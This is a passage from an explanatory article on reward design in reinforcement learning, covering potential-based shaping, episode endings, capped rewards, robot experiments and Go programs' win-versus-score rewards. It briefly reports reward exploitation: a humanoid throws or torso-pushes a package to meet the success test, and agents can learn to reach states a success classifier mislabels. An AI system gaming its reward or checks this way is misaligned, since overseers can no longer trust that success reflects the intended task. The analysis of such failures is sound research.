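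Grześ applies this rule to time limits too. This is correct if the algorithm treats the limit as the end of all reward, but if it bootstraps at a truncation, the designer should leave the potential unchanged. Under shaping, an accurate learner estimates the value of the next state as $V(s_N)-\Phi(s_N)$, where $V$ is the value without shaping. That estimate already subtracts the potential, so setting the potential to zero as well would subtract it once too often.

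### Do all failures have to look the same?

With a success-only reward, the corrected total for every episode that misses the goal is $-\Phi(s_0)$. An arm that ran out of time 3 cm from the target gets the same total as one that ended 30 cm away. In *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) object that the agent can't tell from these totals how far it was from the goal, so the shaping gives its exploration no lasting direction.

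One answer is that the two failures are equally bad under the designer's reward, so a method that ranked them differently would change the task. The shaping can also help before an episode ends, because a bootstrapping algorithm updates its estimates after every step and so learns from a positive shaping reward as soon as the arm moves closer. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that such a learner makes the same updates as one that gets no shaping but starts with the potential added to its estimates. The potential therefore works like a first guess that the agent's experience gradually overrides. The objection is stronger against algorithms that learn only from an episode's total reward.

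Cipollone and colleagues leave the bias in during training and remove it afterwards. They first solve a simplified version of the task, such as moving between the rooms of a building while ignoring individual steps, and use its values as the potential for the full version. They don't set the potential to zero at the end of an episode, which biases the reward. One learner trains on this biased reward and chooses the actions, while a second learner trains on the same steps with the original reward. They keep only the second learner's policy.

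They prove that this policy converges to the best one for the original task if the algorithm is off-policy, meaning it can learn about one policy from data that another collected. The guarantee holds only if the agent keeps trying every action, and it doesn't cover how long convergence takes. If the biased learner rarely reaches the goal, the other learner has few successes to learn from.

Forbes and colleagues extend the corrected ending to rewards that can't be written as a fixed function of the state, such as a curiosity reward for reaching states the agent can't yet predict. Without correction, a curiosity reward can keep an agent in front of a screen that shows random images. Their methods convert the reward into a potential-based form, which stopped the agent from settling on a worse policy in two small grid tasks.

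### Choosing a potential that speeds up learning

The guarantee covers only which policy is best, and two safe potentials can lead to very different training times. Ng and colleagues suggested using the optimal value $V^*$ of each state as the potential, which seems ideal. With this potential, in the arm's success-only task at $\gamma = 0.99$, a step toward the target always gives a reward of 0, and a step away gives a negative reward, such as −0.018 when the target is ten steps away. The learner only has to find the action that gives 0.

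Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that even $V^*$ can fail as a potential, depending on the starting value of the agent's estimates. They trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid. When the estimates started at 0.01, it learned quickly and reliably. When they started at 0, it also learned quickly but took much longer to become reliable. When they started at −1 or 1, it hadn't learned the task after 100,000 steps.

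These effects again come from optimistic and pessimistic estimates. At 1 the agent has to try every action, while at −1 it tends to repeat whatever it did first.

#### Shifting the potential

A neural network's initial estimates are hard to control, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. Adding $b/(\gamma-1)$ to the potential of every non-terminal state adds $b$ to the reward for every step that doesn't end the episode. If the task gives −1 per step and the estimates start at 0, a shift of $b=1$ cancels the penalty on those steps, leaving only the differences in the original potential as reward.

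As with the survival bonus earlier, the last step has to balance the shift. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a shift of $b = 1$ gives the agent about 20 extra reward when the episode ends. In a grid task with −1 per step and a limit of 250 steps, the agent received this bonus at the time limit as well as at the goal. It learned the task very quickly in some runs, but in others it got stuck returning to the place where it had once run out of time. Bootstrapping at the limit and keeping the usual potential there should prevent this.

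They also tested the shift with neural networks, with ten training runs per setting. In Mountain Car, a car has to build up speed in a valley to get over a hill, and the agent gets −1 per step. With the car's speed as the potential, a shift of 1 gave the best results, and the agent solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1. In CartPole, where the agent gets +1 per step, any positive shift kept its performance close to zero. A positive shift lowers the potentials, so the agent gets a large positive shaping reward when the pole falls. The best policy is still to keep the pole up, but early in training the agent learns to let it fall.

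#### Size and step length

A potential can also be too large. Suppose the arm gets 1 for success and the designer uses $10e^{-d/10}$ as the potential. Entering the target from 2.1 cm gives $1-8.1=-7.1$, while waiting one step loses only 0.08. Waiting forever loses 8.1, so entering is still better by exactly 1, but the learner has to estimate losses hundreds of steps ahead to find that out. Until then, it may hover just as it did with the closeness bonus. With a potential a tenth as large, entering gives +0.19 immediately. Müller and Kudenko derive a general bound, which means that if the learner's estimates start at zero, the potential should stay below the reward for reaching the goal.

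The shaping reward is positive only if $\gamma\Phi(s')$ is greater than $\Phi(s)$, so a very small improvement gives a negative reward. With a potential of $100-d$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, an arm 50 cm from the target has to move about 0.5 cm closer in one step for the reward to be positive, and an arm at the edge of the target has to move about 1 cm closer. The arm is right to slow down so that it can stop accurately, but it then gets negative shaping rewards.

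With the potential $e^{-d/10}$, the smallest step that gets a reward with the right sign is 0.1 cm at every distance. Müller and Kudenko use exponential potentials because they can keep this minimum constant. No continuous potential gives the right sign for every small step.

#### Stages and changing potentials

For tasks with several stages, distance may be the wrong measure of progress. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a task as a small diagram of stages and can generate shaping rewards from it automatically. In one example, a robot gets a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to an office, and the episode ends with no reward if it steps on a decoration. The diagram records whether the robot has the coffee, so the potential can be higher once it does. If the potential is zero when the episode ends, a robot that fetches the coffee and then steps on a decoration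 loses the shaping reward it got for fetching the coffee.

More recent methods let the potential change during training, for example by basing it on value estimates that improve as the agent learns. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* compares twelve families of adaptive reward methods and treats the link between the speed of reward changes and the learner's stability as an open problem.

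The terms in the telescoping sum cancel only if a state has the same potential when the agent arrives as when it leaves. Forbes and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a potential may depend on time as long as this condition holds. An algorithm with experience replay can break the condition by storing shaped rewards, because the stored steps then mix old and new potentials. Storing the original rewards and recalculating the shaping each time they are used avoids this problem.

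### Capping the reward at the threshold

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the designer's own reward, including any preference for extra accuracy or speed. If that reward grows with the margin past the threshold, the trained arm should keep improving past it with or without shaping. A designer who wants to prevent this has to make the reward itself constant past the threshold.

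For the distance reward, the simplest cap is

$$r = -\max(0,\,d-2),$$

which penalises only the distance outside the tolerance. We can apply it to the four behaviours from the first section, where the arm starts 22 cm away and the episode lasts 50 steps.

| Behaviour | Distance | Capped distance |
|---|---|---|
| Enters at step 20 and sweeps on through | −637 | −541 |
| Enters at step 20 and holds at the edge | −290 | −190 |
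| Enters at step 20, moves on to the centre and holds | −231 | −190 |
| Enters at step 10, at twice the speed, and holds at the edge | −190 | −90 |

The arm still does better by arriving early and staying, but it no longer gains anything by moving from the edge of the target to its centre. The reward inside the target is 0, the same as after the episode ends. If the arm can stay inside, its best return is therefore the same whether the episode ends on arrival or continues.

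Capping the closeness bonus removes the reward for extra accuracy but not the reward for extra time. If the designer holds the bonus at its edge value of 0.82 everywhere inside the target, the arm gains nothing by centring itself, but it still gets 0.81 per step for waiting outside. If success ends the episode, the capped bonus therefore causes the same hovering as the original one.

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives an example reward function for DeepRacer, its small self-driving race car, in which the reward rises in steps as the car gets closer to the centre line. The steps are at distances of 50%, 25% and 10% of the track's width. On a track 1 metre wide, the car gains nothing by getting closer once it is within 10 cm of the centre. But a car 24 cm away also has to get 14 cm closer before its reward changes, so it learns nothing from a smaller correction. A reward that rose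 steadily until the car was 10 cm from the centre and then stayed flat would have the same cap, but would also reward small corrections farther out.

Smooth curves that level off have a similar drawback far from the goal. (The Go program KataGo uses one for its margin of victory, so each further point counts for less.) With $e^{-d/10}$, moving 1 cm closer raises the reward by 0.064 from 5 cm away, but by only 0.0007 from 50 cm away. Noise in the learner's estimates could easily hide the smaller change. Using $e^{-d/50}$ instead makes the change at 50 cm about ten times larger, but it reduces the value of the last 2 cm from 0.18 to 0.04 per step, which matters only if the designer wants the extra accuracy.

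A designer can also provide a steep reward early in training and withdraw it later. Forbes and colleagues describe a method called PIES that gradually reduces the weight of the shaping reward to zero. The agent then trains only on the original reward, so the shaping can no longer change which policy is best. Reducing the weight sooner gives the agent less help, and the designer has to choose the schedule without knowing how long the agent will need the shaping reward.

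Even when the reward is the same everywhere inside the target, the arm doesn't always stop at the edge. Suppose the arm gets +1 for each step within 2 cm of the centre, and its fingertip shakes along the line to the target with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. If it aims for the edge, it is inside only half the time. Aiming 1.5 cm from the centre raises this to 84%, and aiming 1 cm from the centre raises it to 98%. Aiming closer still can add only another 2 percentage points. The average reward therefore rises as the arm aims further inside, then levels off, so the arm learns to keep a margin of about the size of its errors. An arm that trains in a simulator with no noise has no such reason to move inward, and on a real robot a slight disturbance could push it out of the target.

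## What robot experiments show

We can calculate which behaviour has the highest return, but training may produce a different one. Vasan and colleagues trained the reaching arm with three different rewards and compared the resulting policies' behaviour.

### Three rewards for the same arm

They used the simulated Reacher task in an easy version and a hard one, which differ in the size of the target.

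| Formulation | Reward per step | Episode |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding | Minus the distance outside the target, +1 inside | 1,000 steps |
| Contact | 0 outside the target, +1 inside | 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time | −1 | Ends when the fingertip is in the target at near-zero speed |

All the arms learned with Soft Actor-Critic at the same settings and with $\gamma = 0.99$, in 30 training runs for each formulation. Arms with the guiding reward learned fastest. Those with the contact reward were somewhat slower, and the minimum-time arms were slowest and varied most from run to run. A designer who looked only at the learning curves would have picked the guiding reward.

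The researchers then tested all 90 final policies on 500 episodes of 5,000 steps. The minimum-time policies reached the target about three times as fast as the others on the easy task and about twice as fast on the hard one. They also stayed in the target for over 500 steps longer, more than a tenth of the episode.

The minimum-time policies also did well on the other formulations' rewards. When scored by the guiding reward, they matched the policies trained on it in the easy task and beat them in the hard one. But policies trained with the guiding and contact rewards did poorly on the minimum-time task, because they struggled to come almost to rest inside the target.

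### What else changed along with the reward?

Vasan and colleagues conclude that the minimum-time formulation leads to better final policies. That is a fair description of the results, but it's hard to say which part of the formulation made the policies better.

The reward formulas don't predict this result. The contact reward is highest for an arm that arrives early and stays, which is what the tests measured. The minimum-time reward doesn't depend on anything after arrival. If training had found the best policy for each reward, the contact arms should have stayed in the target at least as long as the minimum-time arms. The difference must come from how the algorithm learned, and the three set-ups differ in several ways that affect learning.

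Only the minimum-time version required the arm to arrive at near-zero speed. An arm trained this way has to brake inside the target, so it gets a lot of practice with states where it is still moving there. The other two versions give the same reward inside the target at any speed, and the arm loses reward only if it later drifts out. The braking requirement alone could explain why the minimum-time arms stayed longer.

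Ending the episode on success also changes the training data. The algorithm stores the last 100,000 steps, which cover 100 targets if every episode lasts 1,000 steps. If a minimum-time arm finishes in 50 steps, the same number of steps covers 2,000 targets, and very few of the steps show an arm sitting still.

Finally, the rewards differ in sign. Subtracting 1 from the contact reward gives −1 outside the target and 0 inside. In episodes of fixed length this leaves the best policy unchanged, but as we saw earlier, negative rewards can make an agent explore more. An arm that arrives and stays then gets exactly the same rewards as under the minimum-time formulation. A clean comparison could therefore move from one formulation to the other by changing one thing at a time:

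| Reward per step | Episode | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| +1 in the target, 0 otherwise | 1,000 steps | (contact reward) |
| 0 in the target, −1 otherwise | 1,000 steps | Sign of the reward |
| 0 in the target and nearly at rest, −1 otherwise | 1,000 steps | Requirement to brake |
| The same | 50 steps | Number of targets seen |
| The same | Ends on success | Termination |

If a designer ended episodes with the guiding reward when the arm came to rest in the target, the arm would get +1 for each step it kept moving inside, so the reward would encourage it never to stop. The designer would also have to drop the +1 and keep only the distance penalty.

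In tests on two real arms, success meant that the target filled a certain share of the camera image, with no condition on speed, and episodes with the guiding reward lasted only 150 steps. The minimum-time policies still stayed on the target longer, but they were only marginally faster. This hints that the braking requirement and the number of targets explained much of the gap in simulation, but it doesn't prove it, because the real arms also worked from images and had a different guiding reward.

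### How often an untrained arm reaches the goal

A reward of −1 on every step gives the agent no useful information until it first reaches the goal. Vasan and colleagues therefore counted how often an untrained policy, which acts at random, reaches the goal in 20,000 steps, both in Reacher and in a task where the agent has to swing a ball into a cup.

How often the arm hit the target depended heavily on the time limit. A longer limit gives the arm more time to reach the target by chance, but it can also leave the arm stuck in a bad position. Time limits that produced more hits also led to better learning. Because running out of time doesn't end their minimum-time episodes, the researchers recommend tuning the limit like any other setting of the algorithm. The limit still has to be long enough for the arm to cross the workspace, since otherwise the arm could succeed only from lucky starting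 positions.

The researchers' rule of thumb was at least 10 hits in 20,000 steps. At that rate, the store of 100,000 steps contains about 50 hits. The algorithm learns from random batches of 256 stored steps, so about one batch in eight includes a hit.

The rule was then used to choose time limits for four real robots, which learned from camera images without demonstrations. Each robot had five training runs.

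| Robot and goal | Hits in 20,000 steps | Training steps | Hours of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm, move a wrist camera close to a bean bag | 7.8 to 13.0, depending on the time limit | 60,000 | 0.7 |
| UR5 arm, reach a red blob on a screen | 14.4 | 100,000 | 1.1 |
| Create, a wheeled robot, reach a green sticky note | 18.8 | 100,000 | 1.25 |
| Vector, a small wheeled robot, drive up to its charger | 11.0 | 160,000 | 4.4 |

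All four learned their tasks. The paper's summary says that training took two to three hours, but Vector needed more than four, even without counting resets and battery charging. (The hours here are the number of steps divided by the control rate. For the Franka arm, the paper lists 1.11 hours, which doesn't match its own step count.)

The robot experiments are only a weak test of the rule, because the researchers chose time limits that would put the robots above the threshold. The results therefore don't show whether a robot well below it would have failed. The evidence that hits predict learning comes mainly from the simulations.

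### When success is too rare to learn from

A random policy will occasionally hit a reachable target, but it will almost never plug in a charger. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) compared several rewards on 12 simulated tabletop tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark. Agents succeeded 17% of the time when they got 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and 74% of the time with the benchmark's hand-written dense rewards.

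Two automatic methods did even better. In both, a language model writes the reward as code, trains policies on it and revises the code. Eureka, an existing method that revises the code using statistics from training, reached 87%. The researchers' Reward Design Agent, which also examines videos of the trained policies, reached 90% and was the only method to solve the charger task.

The automatic methods had more chances to get the reward right, though. For each task, the Reward Design Agent tried four candidate rewards in each of five rounds, with 50 million training steps per candidate. Nobody revised the hand-written rewards during the experiment. The gap between 74% and 90% is therefore partly due to the extra trial and error. This objection doesn't apply to the much larger gap between 17% and 74%.

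Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2024), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, also found that across 29 simulated tasks, policies trained on the task's own reward generally did worse than policies trained only on the benchmark's hand-written heuristic rewards. For manipulation, the task's own reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise, but for walking and flying robots it was based on progress. Rare success therefore can't explain the whole result.

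Turning the hints into potential-based shaping did no better than using the task reward alone. The paper concludes that a guarantee about the best policy is of little practical use when training data is limited. However, this was a harsh test of shaping because it used the hint reward itself as the potential. That reward can depend on the action as well as the state, while the standard guarantee requires a potential that depends only on the state.

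Their own method, HEPO, uses the hints but limits the harm they can do. It trains one policy on the hints alone and a second policy on

$$(1+\alpha)\,r + h,$$

where $r$ is the task reward and $h$ is the hint. If the second policy does worse on the task than the first, $\alpha$ rises and the task reward counts for more. If it does better, $\alpha$ falls. HEPO outperformed all the other methods they tested, including training on the hints alone.

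#### Success with human help

Another solution is to keep the simple reward and have a person show the robot what success looks like. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that trains real robots this way. An operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, then watches the robot practise and takes over briefly when it goes wrong. The table shows the success rates on three tasks with and without this help.

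| Human help | Inserting a memory card | Fitting a car dashboard panel | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full system | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Half of each training batch comes from the human data, so the algorithm learns from successful steps from the start. This may not be enough. In the dashboard experiment, even 200 demonstrations didn't get the robot to succeed once, and it needed corrections that started from its own mistakes.

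In *Res-HIL* (2026), another team ran HIL-SERL on five tasks. On the three insertion tasks, its successful attempts took 2.04 to 2.65 seconds, faster than any other method tested. It never succeeded on the two cable tasks. The team's own method, which starts from a policy trained on 20 demonstrations and improves it with human corrections, learned all five tasks. It took 5.46 seconds on average, but that average includes the cable tasks, for which HIL-SERL has no times.

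Despite the failures, a success-only reward can work for cables. Luo and colleagues used HIL-SERL to train robots to push a cable into a clip and to fit a timing belt, with a 100% success rate on both. The belt took six hours of training, compared with one to two and a half hours for the other tasks.

### Rewards for each stage

A designer can also split a task into stages and give a higher reward for each one. To open a cabinet door, for example, a robot has to reach the handle, grasp it and pull, then let go and leave the door steady. Mu, Liu and Su (2024), in *DrS*, start from a reward equal to the number of the current stage, $k$, and add a learned term that encourages progress within the stage:

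$$R = k + \tfrac{1}{3}\tanh\bigl(D_k(s')\bigr).$$

Here $D_k$ is a classifier trained to distinguish attempts that got past stage $k$ from those that did not, and $\tanh$ limits the classifier's output to between −1 and 1. A step in stage 1 therefore earns a reward between 0.67 and 1.33, and a step in stage 2 earns between 1.67 and 2.33, so a step in a later stage always earns more than a step in an earlier one.

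The classifier resembles the discriminator in GAIL, but it distinguishes successes from failures rather than the expert from the agent. Once the agent is as good as the expert, GAIL's comparison becomes uninformative. Successes still differ from failures, so designers can reuse the reward to train new agents.

For the cabinet door, the designer only has to write two yes-or-no tests: whether the robot has grasped the handle and whether the door is open far enough. The hand-written reward has over 100 lines of code and 10 candidate terms. Mu and colleagues tested their method on more than 1,000 variants of three kinds of task, using objects the reward had not been trained on. The learned rewards led to better and faster learning than a success-only reward, and on some tasks they did about as well as the hand-written ones.

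If success ends the episode, a reward like this can make the agent hover near the goal, as the closeness bonus did. If success counts as stage 3 and $\gamma = 0.99$, staying in stage 2 forever can be worth up to 233, while finishing gives at most 3.33 once. The best policy would then hold the door almost open.

Rewards for an earlier stage can also discourage an agent from trying the next stage during learning, even if the best policy would continue to it. In a simulated basketball task, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues consistently found that rewards for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from trying to throw it.

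### Reaching the goal in the wrong way

A success test usually checks only the result. In one humanoid task, the instruction was to walk to a package, stand behind it, and push it to a target while keeping contact. A humanoid trained with a reward from Eureka threw the package instead. The benchmark counts that as a success because the package ends up at the target.

To measure this gap, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues used a vision-language model, GPT-4.1, to rate five videos of each policy for how well it followed the instructions. They converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Across four humanoid tasks, the Reward Design Agent was rated 0.70 and Eureka 0.47, although Eureka's success rate was slightly higher than the Reward Design Agent's 42%. The hand-written rewards were rated 0.25 and led to success only 8% of the time.

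The package task shows the gap most clearly. Within two rounds of revision, the Reward Design Agent produced a policy that always succeeded but was rated only 0.30, because the humanoid leaned on the package with its torso. The system detected this in the videos and changed the code to reward forward movement of the package only while both hands were touching it. In later rounds the rating rose to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka. The success rate couldn't have guided this improvement because it was already at its maximum.

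The ratings probably favour the new method somewhat. The Reward Design Agent uses another vision-language model, GPT-5, to choose between candidate rewards, so it selects for something close to what the final test measures, while Eureka does not use the videos at all. The published version also reports lower success than Eureka on some tasks and presents better adherence to instructions as the main contribution. Still, people can easily tell throwing a package from pushing it without a model's rating.

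### Detecting success on a real robot

A simulator tracks the position of every object, but on a real robot, success has to be judged from camera images. For each task in HIL-SERL, Luo and colleagues trained a classifier on about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which took about five minutes to collect. The classifier gives a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. Tasks that involve grasping also have a small penalty for using the gripper, to discourage needless opening and closing.

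*HACTS* (2025) uses nearly the same method to train a robot to close a rubbish bin, and queries the classifier at every step. If the first positive result ends the episode, the reward is success-only; otherwise it works like the contact reward. Luo and colleagues say they aim to maximise the probability of success on each attempt, which fits a success-only reward better.

The classifiers in HIL-SERL were usually more than 95% accurate, but with five failures for every success, a classifier that labeled everything a failure would be 83% accurate. Small error rates also add up when the software checks every step. If each step before success has an independent 1% chance of a false positive, 39% of 50-step attempts will contain at least one. The agent can make this worse by learning to reach states that the classifier mislabels as success. To reduce such errors, Luo and colleagues collected extra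 examples that the classifier got wrong.

The trained robots were reliable and quick. The table compares them with robots trained to imitate human operators. The imitation-trained robots used a similar amount of human data, except in the flipping task, where they had far more demonstrations.

| Task | Training time | Success: imitation | Success: HIL-SERL | Seconds: imitation | Seconds: HIL-SERL |
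|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Fitting a shelf's top panel | 1 h | 35% | 100% | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Handing an object between arms | 2.5 h | 79% | 100% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 h | 46% | 100% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

Across tasks with recorded times, HIL-SERL took 5.4 seconds on average and imitation learning 9.6. Luo and colleagues attribute the speed to discounting, which is consistent with the formula for a success-only reward, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the discount factor $\gamma$. Imitation learning copies the pauses and detours of human operators, and reinforcement learning may remove some of these at any discount factor. Training the same robots at several values of $\gamma$ would show how much of the speedup comes from discounting.

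The system also addresses the problem that a policy may do anything after it passes the goal. For long jobs, Luo and colleagues train a separate policy for each part and use scripted movements in between. Training counts the memory card as inserted just before the latch closes, which makes it easy to pull out for the next attempt. A script can press the card down after the policy finishes. A chain of three policies assembled a complete shelf in 10 of 10 trials, compared with 1 of 10 for imitation learning.

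### A penalty for every step on a real robot

In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), the robot model from the company Physical Intelligence gets −1 per step and a large penalty for failure, with no discounting. People decide whether each episode was a success. The robot has 200 seconds to fold a T-shirt or make an espresso, 500 seconds for a more difficult item of laundry and 600 seconds to assemble a box.

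Without discounting, the failure penalty determines how much extra risk a policy should accept to finish sooner. The robot acts 50 times per second and loses 1 point of reward per action, so ten seconds reduce its total reward by 500. If the failure penalty were 10,000, a policy that maximised this reward would accept a failure rate up to 5 percentage points higher to save ten seconds per attempt. This acceptable increase in risk is directly proportional to the time saved, whereas under discounting it grows less than proportionally.

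The main measure was throughput, the number of successes per hour. On the harder laundry task and the espresso task, practice on the robot more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. With T-shirts and shorts, the robot practised in two rounds of 300 attempts without human corrections. The first round brought the success rate above 90%, and the second mainly made the robot faster. By the end, throughput was 50% higher than before practice. A reward of −1 per step should encourage the robot to keep getting faster like this, even when its success rate has little room to improve.

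Amin and colleagues didn't compare this reward with a success-only one, however, and the reward doesn't determine speed by itself. A policy they trained on the same data with a different method, advantage-weighted regression, had a reasonable success rate but was much slower. Their tests also don't fully separate success from speed, because running out of time counts as a failure. In box assembly, it was the most common type of failure.

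Any requirement other than speed has to be included in the definition of success. In one test, a T-shirt counted as folded only if the collar was centred and facing up. The researchers laid the shirt out in a way that often caused the original policy to fail. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the new policy met the stricter standard 97% of the time.

### Success at any time and success at the end

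Benchmarks differ in whether they end an episode at success, which makes success rates hard to compare. *AnyBody* ends episodes at success in its block-pushing task but not in its reaching task, and neither Gymnasium nor the *DeepMind Control Suite* ends Reacher episodes at success.

If the episode continues after the arm reaches the target, a benchmark can count a success when the arm is in the target at any step, or only when it is there on the last step. The table applies both rules to a 50-step episode.

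| Behaviour | Success at any time | Success at the end | Share of steps in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters at step 20 and leaves after 5 steps | Yes | No | 10% |
| Enters at step 20 and stays | Yes | Yes | 62% |
| Enters at step 20, then spends half its time inside | Yes | Half the time | About 31% |
| Enters at step 48 and is still passing through when time runs out | Yes | Yes | 6% |

Counting success at any point in the episode gives all four arms the same score. Counting it only at the last step distinguishes an arm that stays at the goal from one that leaves early, but it also counts an arm that is only passing through the goal on that step. If the benchmark ends the episode at success, both rules always give the same result, and neither shows whether the arm would have stayed.

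The rule for counting success in a test can favour one reward over another. An agent trained in episodes that end at the goal is at a disadvantage if the test continues past the goal and counts only the last step. If the test instead counts success at any time, an agent trained to stay in the target gets no credit for staying. Vasan and colleagues let their test episodes continue after the agent reached the target, and reported the steps needed to reach it separately from the steps spent inside it.

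## What games show about winning and winning by more

Go is useful for measuring how far a policy goes past a success threshold, because every completed game ends with a count of points. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each gets a point for every intersection they occupy or surround. White, who plays second, also gets a bonus called komi, usually 7.5 points. The half point prevents ties, so the narrowest possible win is by half a point. Researchers have tried rewarding programs for winning, for the size of the win, and for a mixture of the two.

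### Why a program that is ahead gives points away

DeepMind first trained its Go program AlphaGo to predict human experts' moves, then improved it through self-play in which only winning or losing counted. AlphaGo searches ahead using one neural network that proposes moves and another that estimates the probability of winning. In 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) quotes DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, as saying that the program maximises its probability of winning, not the size of the win. The half-point margin is therefore a poor measure of how close the game was.

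Points affect AlphaGo's choice of move only through the probability of winning. If one move wins by 1 point 90% of the time and another wins by 10 points 80% of the time, the program compares only 90% with 80%. *AlphaGo LSD* (2016) objects to a popular explanation that AlphaGo would rather have the 1-point win at 90% than the 10-point win at 80%, because this still makes the margin sound like a secondary goal.

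A program rewarded only for winning may give up a few points to remove a danger, because this raises its chance of winning. It may also lose points once the game is decided, since its lead can shrink from 10.5 points to 0.5 without any move lowering its expected reward.

The search does little to prevent the second kind of loss. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* describes KataGo, a program that uses much the same search as AlphaGo's successors. At each step, the search explores the move $m$ with the highest value of

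$$q_m + 1.1\,p_m\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_m}.$$

Here $q_m$ is the mean result the search has found after move $m$, and $p_m$ is the probability the network gave that move before the search began. The search has tried move $m$ $n_m$ times and all moves together $n$ times. Wu (2020), who developed KataGo, notes that if $q_m$ is the same for every move, the search tries moves roughly in proportion to $p_m$. Programs of this family usually play the move they have tried most often, so when every sensible move wins, they play the one the network rated most probable. The network then trains on the search's choices, so self-play does nothing to correct a preference for wasteful moves.

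The same thing happens when a program is far behind, because a loss by half a point is no better than a loss by 50. In 2016 AlphaGo lost the fourth game of its match against the champion Lee Sedol. Kierulf's *Wishful Thinking* describes how its play collapsed once its chance of winning dropped. Moves 87 and 161 were threats that Lee could easily answer, and such moves lose points or future opportunities. A human player would avoid them to protect the score, but in a lost position they barely reduce the expected reward if only winning or losing counts.

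Giving points away does matter if the threshold for winning changes. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *SAI*, point out that these programs train with a komi (the points White gets for moving second) of 7.5 and can't be used at 6.5, which is also common in professional games. A final board that White wins by half a point at 7.5 is a loss by half a point at 6.5.

#### A blind comparison

Players had long said that AlphaGo wasted points, but DeepMind never released the program. So in a follow-up paper, also titled *SAI* (2020), Morandin, Amato and colleagues tested the claim on Leela Zero, an open-source program that reproduces AlphaGo Zero's method. They compared it with SAI, their modified version, which can aim for larger wins.

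Leela Zero and SAI each played White against the same weaker opponent on a 9×9 board. Leela Zero won all 200 of its games, and SAI won 194 of 200. The researchers drew 20 wins by each program, shuffled them and removed the names. Two strong amateurs then worked out the scores and looked for wasteful moves by the winner.

| | Leela Zero | SAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average winning margin | 6.3 points | 16.0 points |
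| Games without a suboptimal move | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Wins when the two programs played each other | 359 of 400 | 41 of 400 |

Leela Zero was a much stronger player, although it wasted more points, so a large margin against a weak opponent is a poor guide to a program's strength. The sample is small, and the margins differed so much that the assessors may have guessed which program they were looking at.

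### Training on the score instead

The obvious remedy is to use the final score difference as the reward. In theory, this should also produce a program that wins. Go has no dice or hidden cards, so if a player can force a win, the move that guarantees the best score is also a winning move. Yet Go programmers had long believed that training on the score doesn't work.

Morandin and colleagues explained in 2018 that because the search averages values over many positions, a small chance of a huge win can outweigh a large chance of a narrow one. Suppose one move wins by half a point 95% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point, for an average score of 0.45. Another move wins by 30.5 points 30% of the time and otherwise loses by 10.5, for an average of 1.8. A program that maximises the average score picks the second move, even though that move loses 70% of the time.

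*Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (Pasqualini, Amato and colleagues, 2022) gives experimental evidence that the programmers were right, at least about programs like AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learns entirely by playing against itself.

#### Why the leader should want a quiet game

Pasqualini and colleagues explain the weakness in terms of risk. A player who wants to win should treat uncertainty about the score differently when ahead and when behind, while a player who wants the highest average score should ignore that uncertainty.

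To see why, suppose the final margin follows a normal distribution. The table gives the probability of winning from a calm position, where the margin's standard deviation is 5 points, and from a wild one, where it is 10.

| Expected margin | Calm position | Wild position |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points ahead | 84% | 69% |
| Level | 50% | 50% |
| 5 points behind | 16% | 31% |

A player can sometimes improve the chance of winning by giving up points to make a position calmer or wilder. A player who is 5 points ahead in a wild position can give up 2 points to calm it down, which raises the chance of winning from 69% to 73%. A player who is 5 points behind in a calm position can give up 2 points to make it wild and go from 16% to 24%. A program that maximises the average score would make neither trade.

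The same calculation shows how a program trained on the score could lose from a nearly level position. A move with an expected margin of half a point and a standard deviation of 1 wins 69% of the time, while a move with an expected margin of 1 point and a standard deviation of 10 wins 54% of the time. A program trained on the score chooses the second move because its expected margin is larger.

Go itself isn't random, so Pasqualini and colleagues propose that the uncertainty comes from the players' own imperfection. A program that can't calculate a position to the end faces something like a game of chance, and the spread of possible scores depends on how unclear the position is. They checked this with AlphaZero-like software and a human expert. Wu notes that in many strategy games, strong human players choose simple moves when winning and complicated ones when losing.

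A program rewarded for winning would thus have two good reasons to give up points, one when ahead and one when behind. It would also tend to waste points when they no longer matter. An observer who sees only the final margin can't tell these three cases apart.

### KataGo's compromise

Wu wanted KataGo to be useful to people who analyse their own games, and to play sensibly in handicap games, where one side starts at a disadvantage. The program therefore gets a large reward for winning and a smaller one for the score. If $x$ is the final score difference, the total is

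$$u(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x) + c\,\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right).$$

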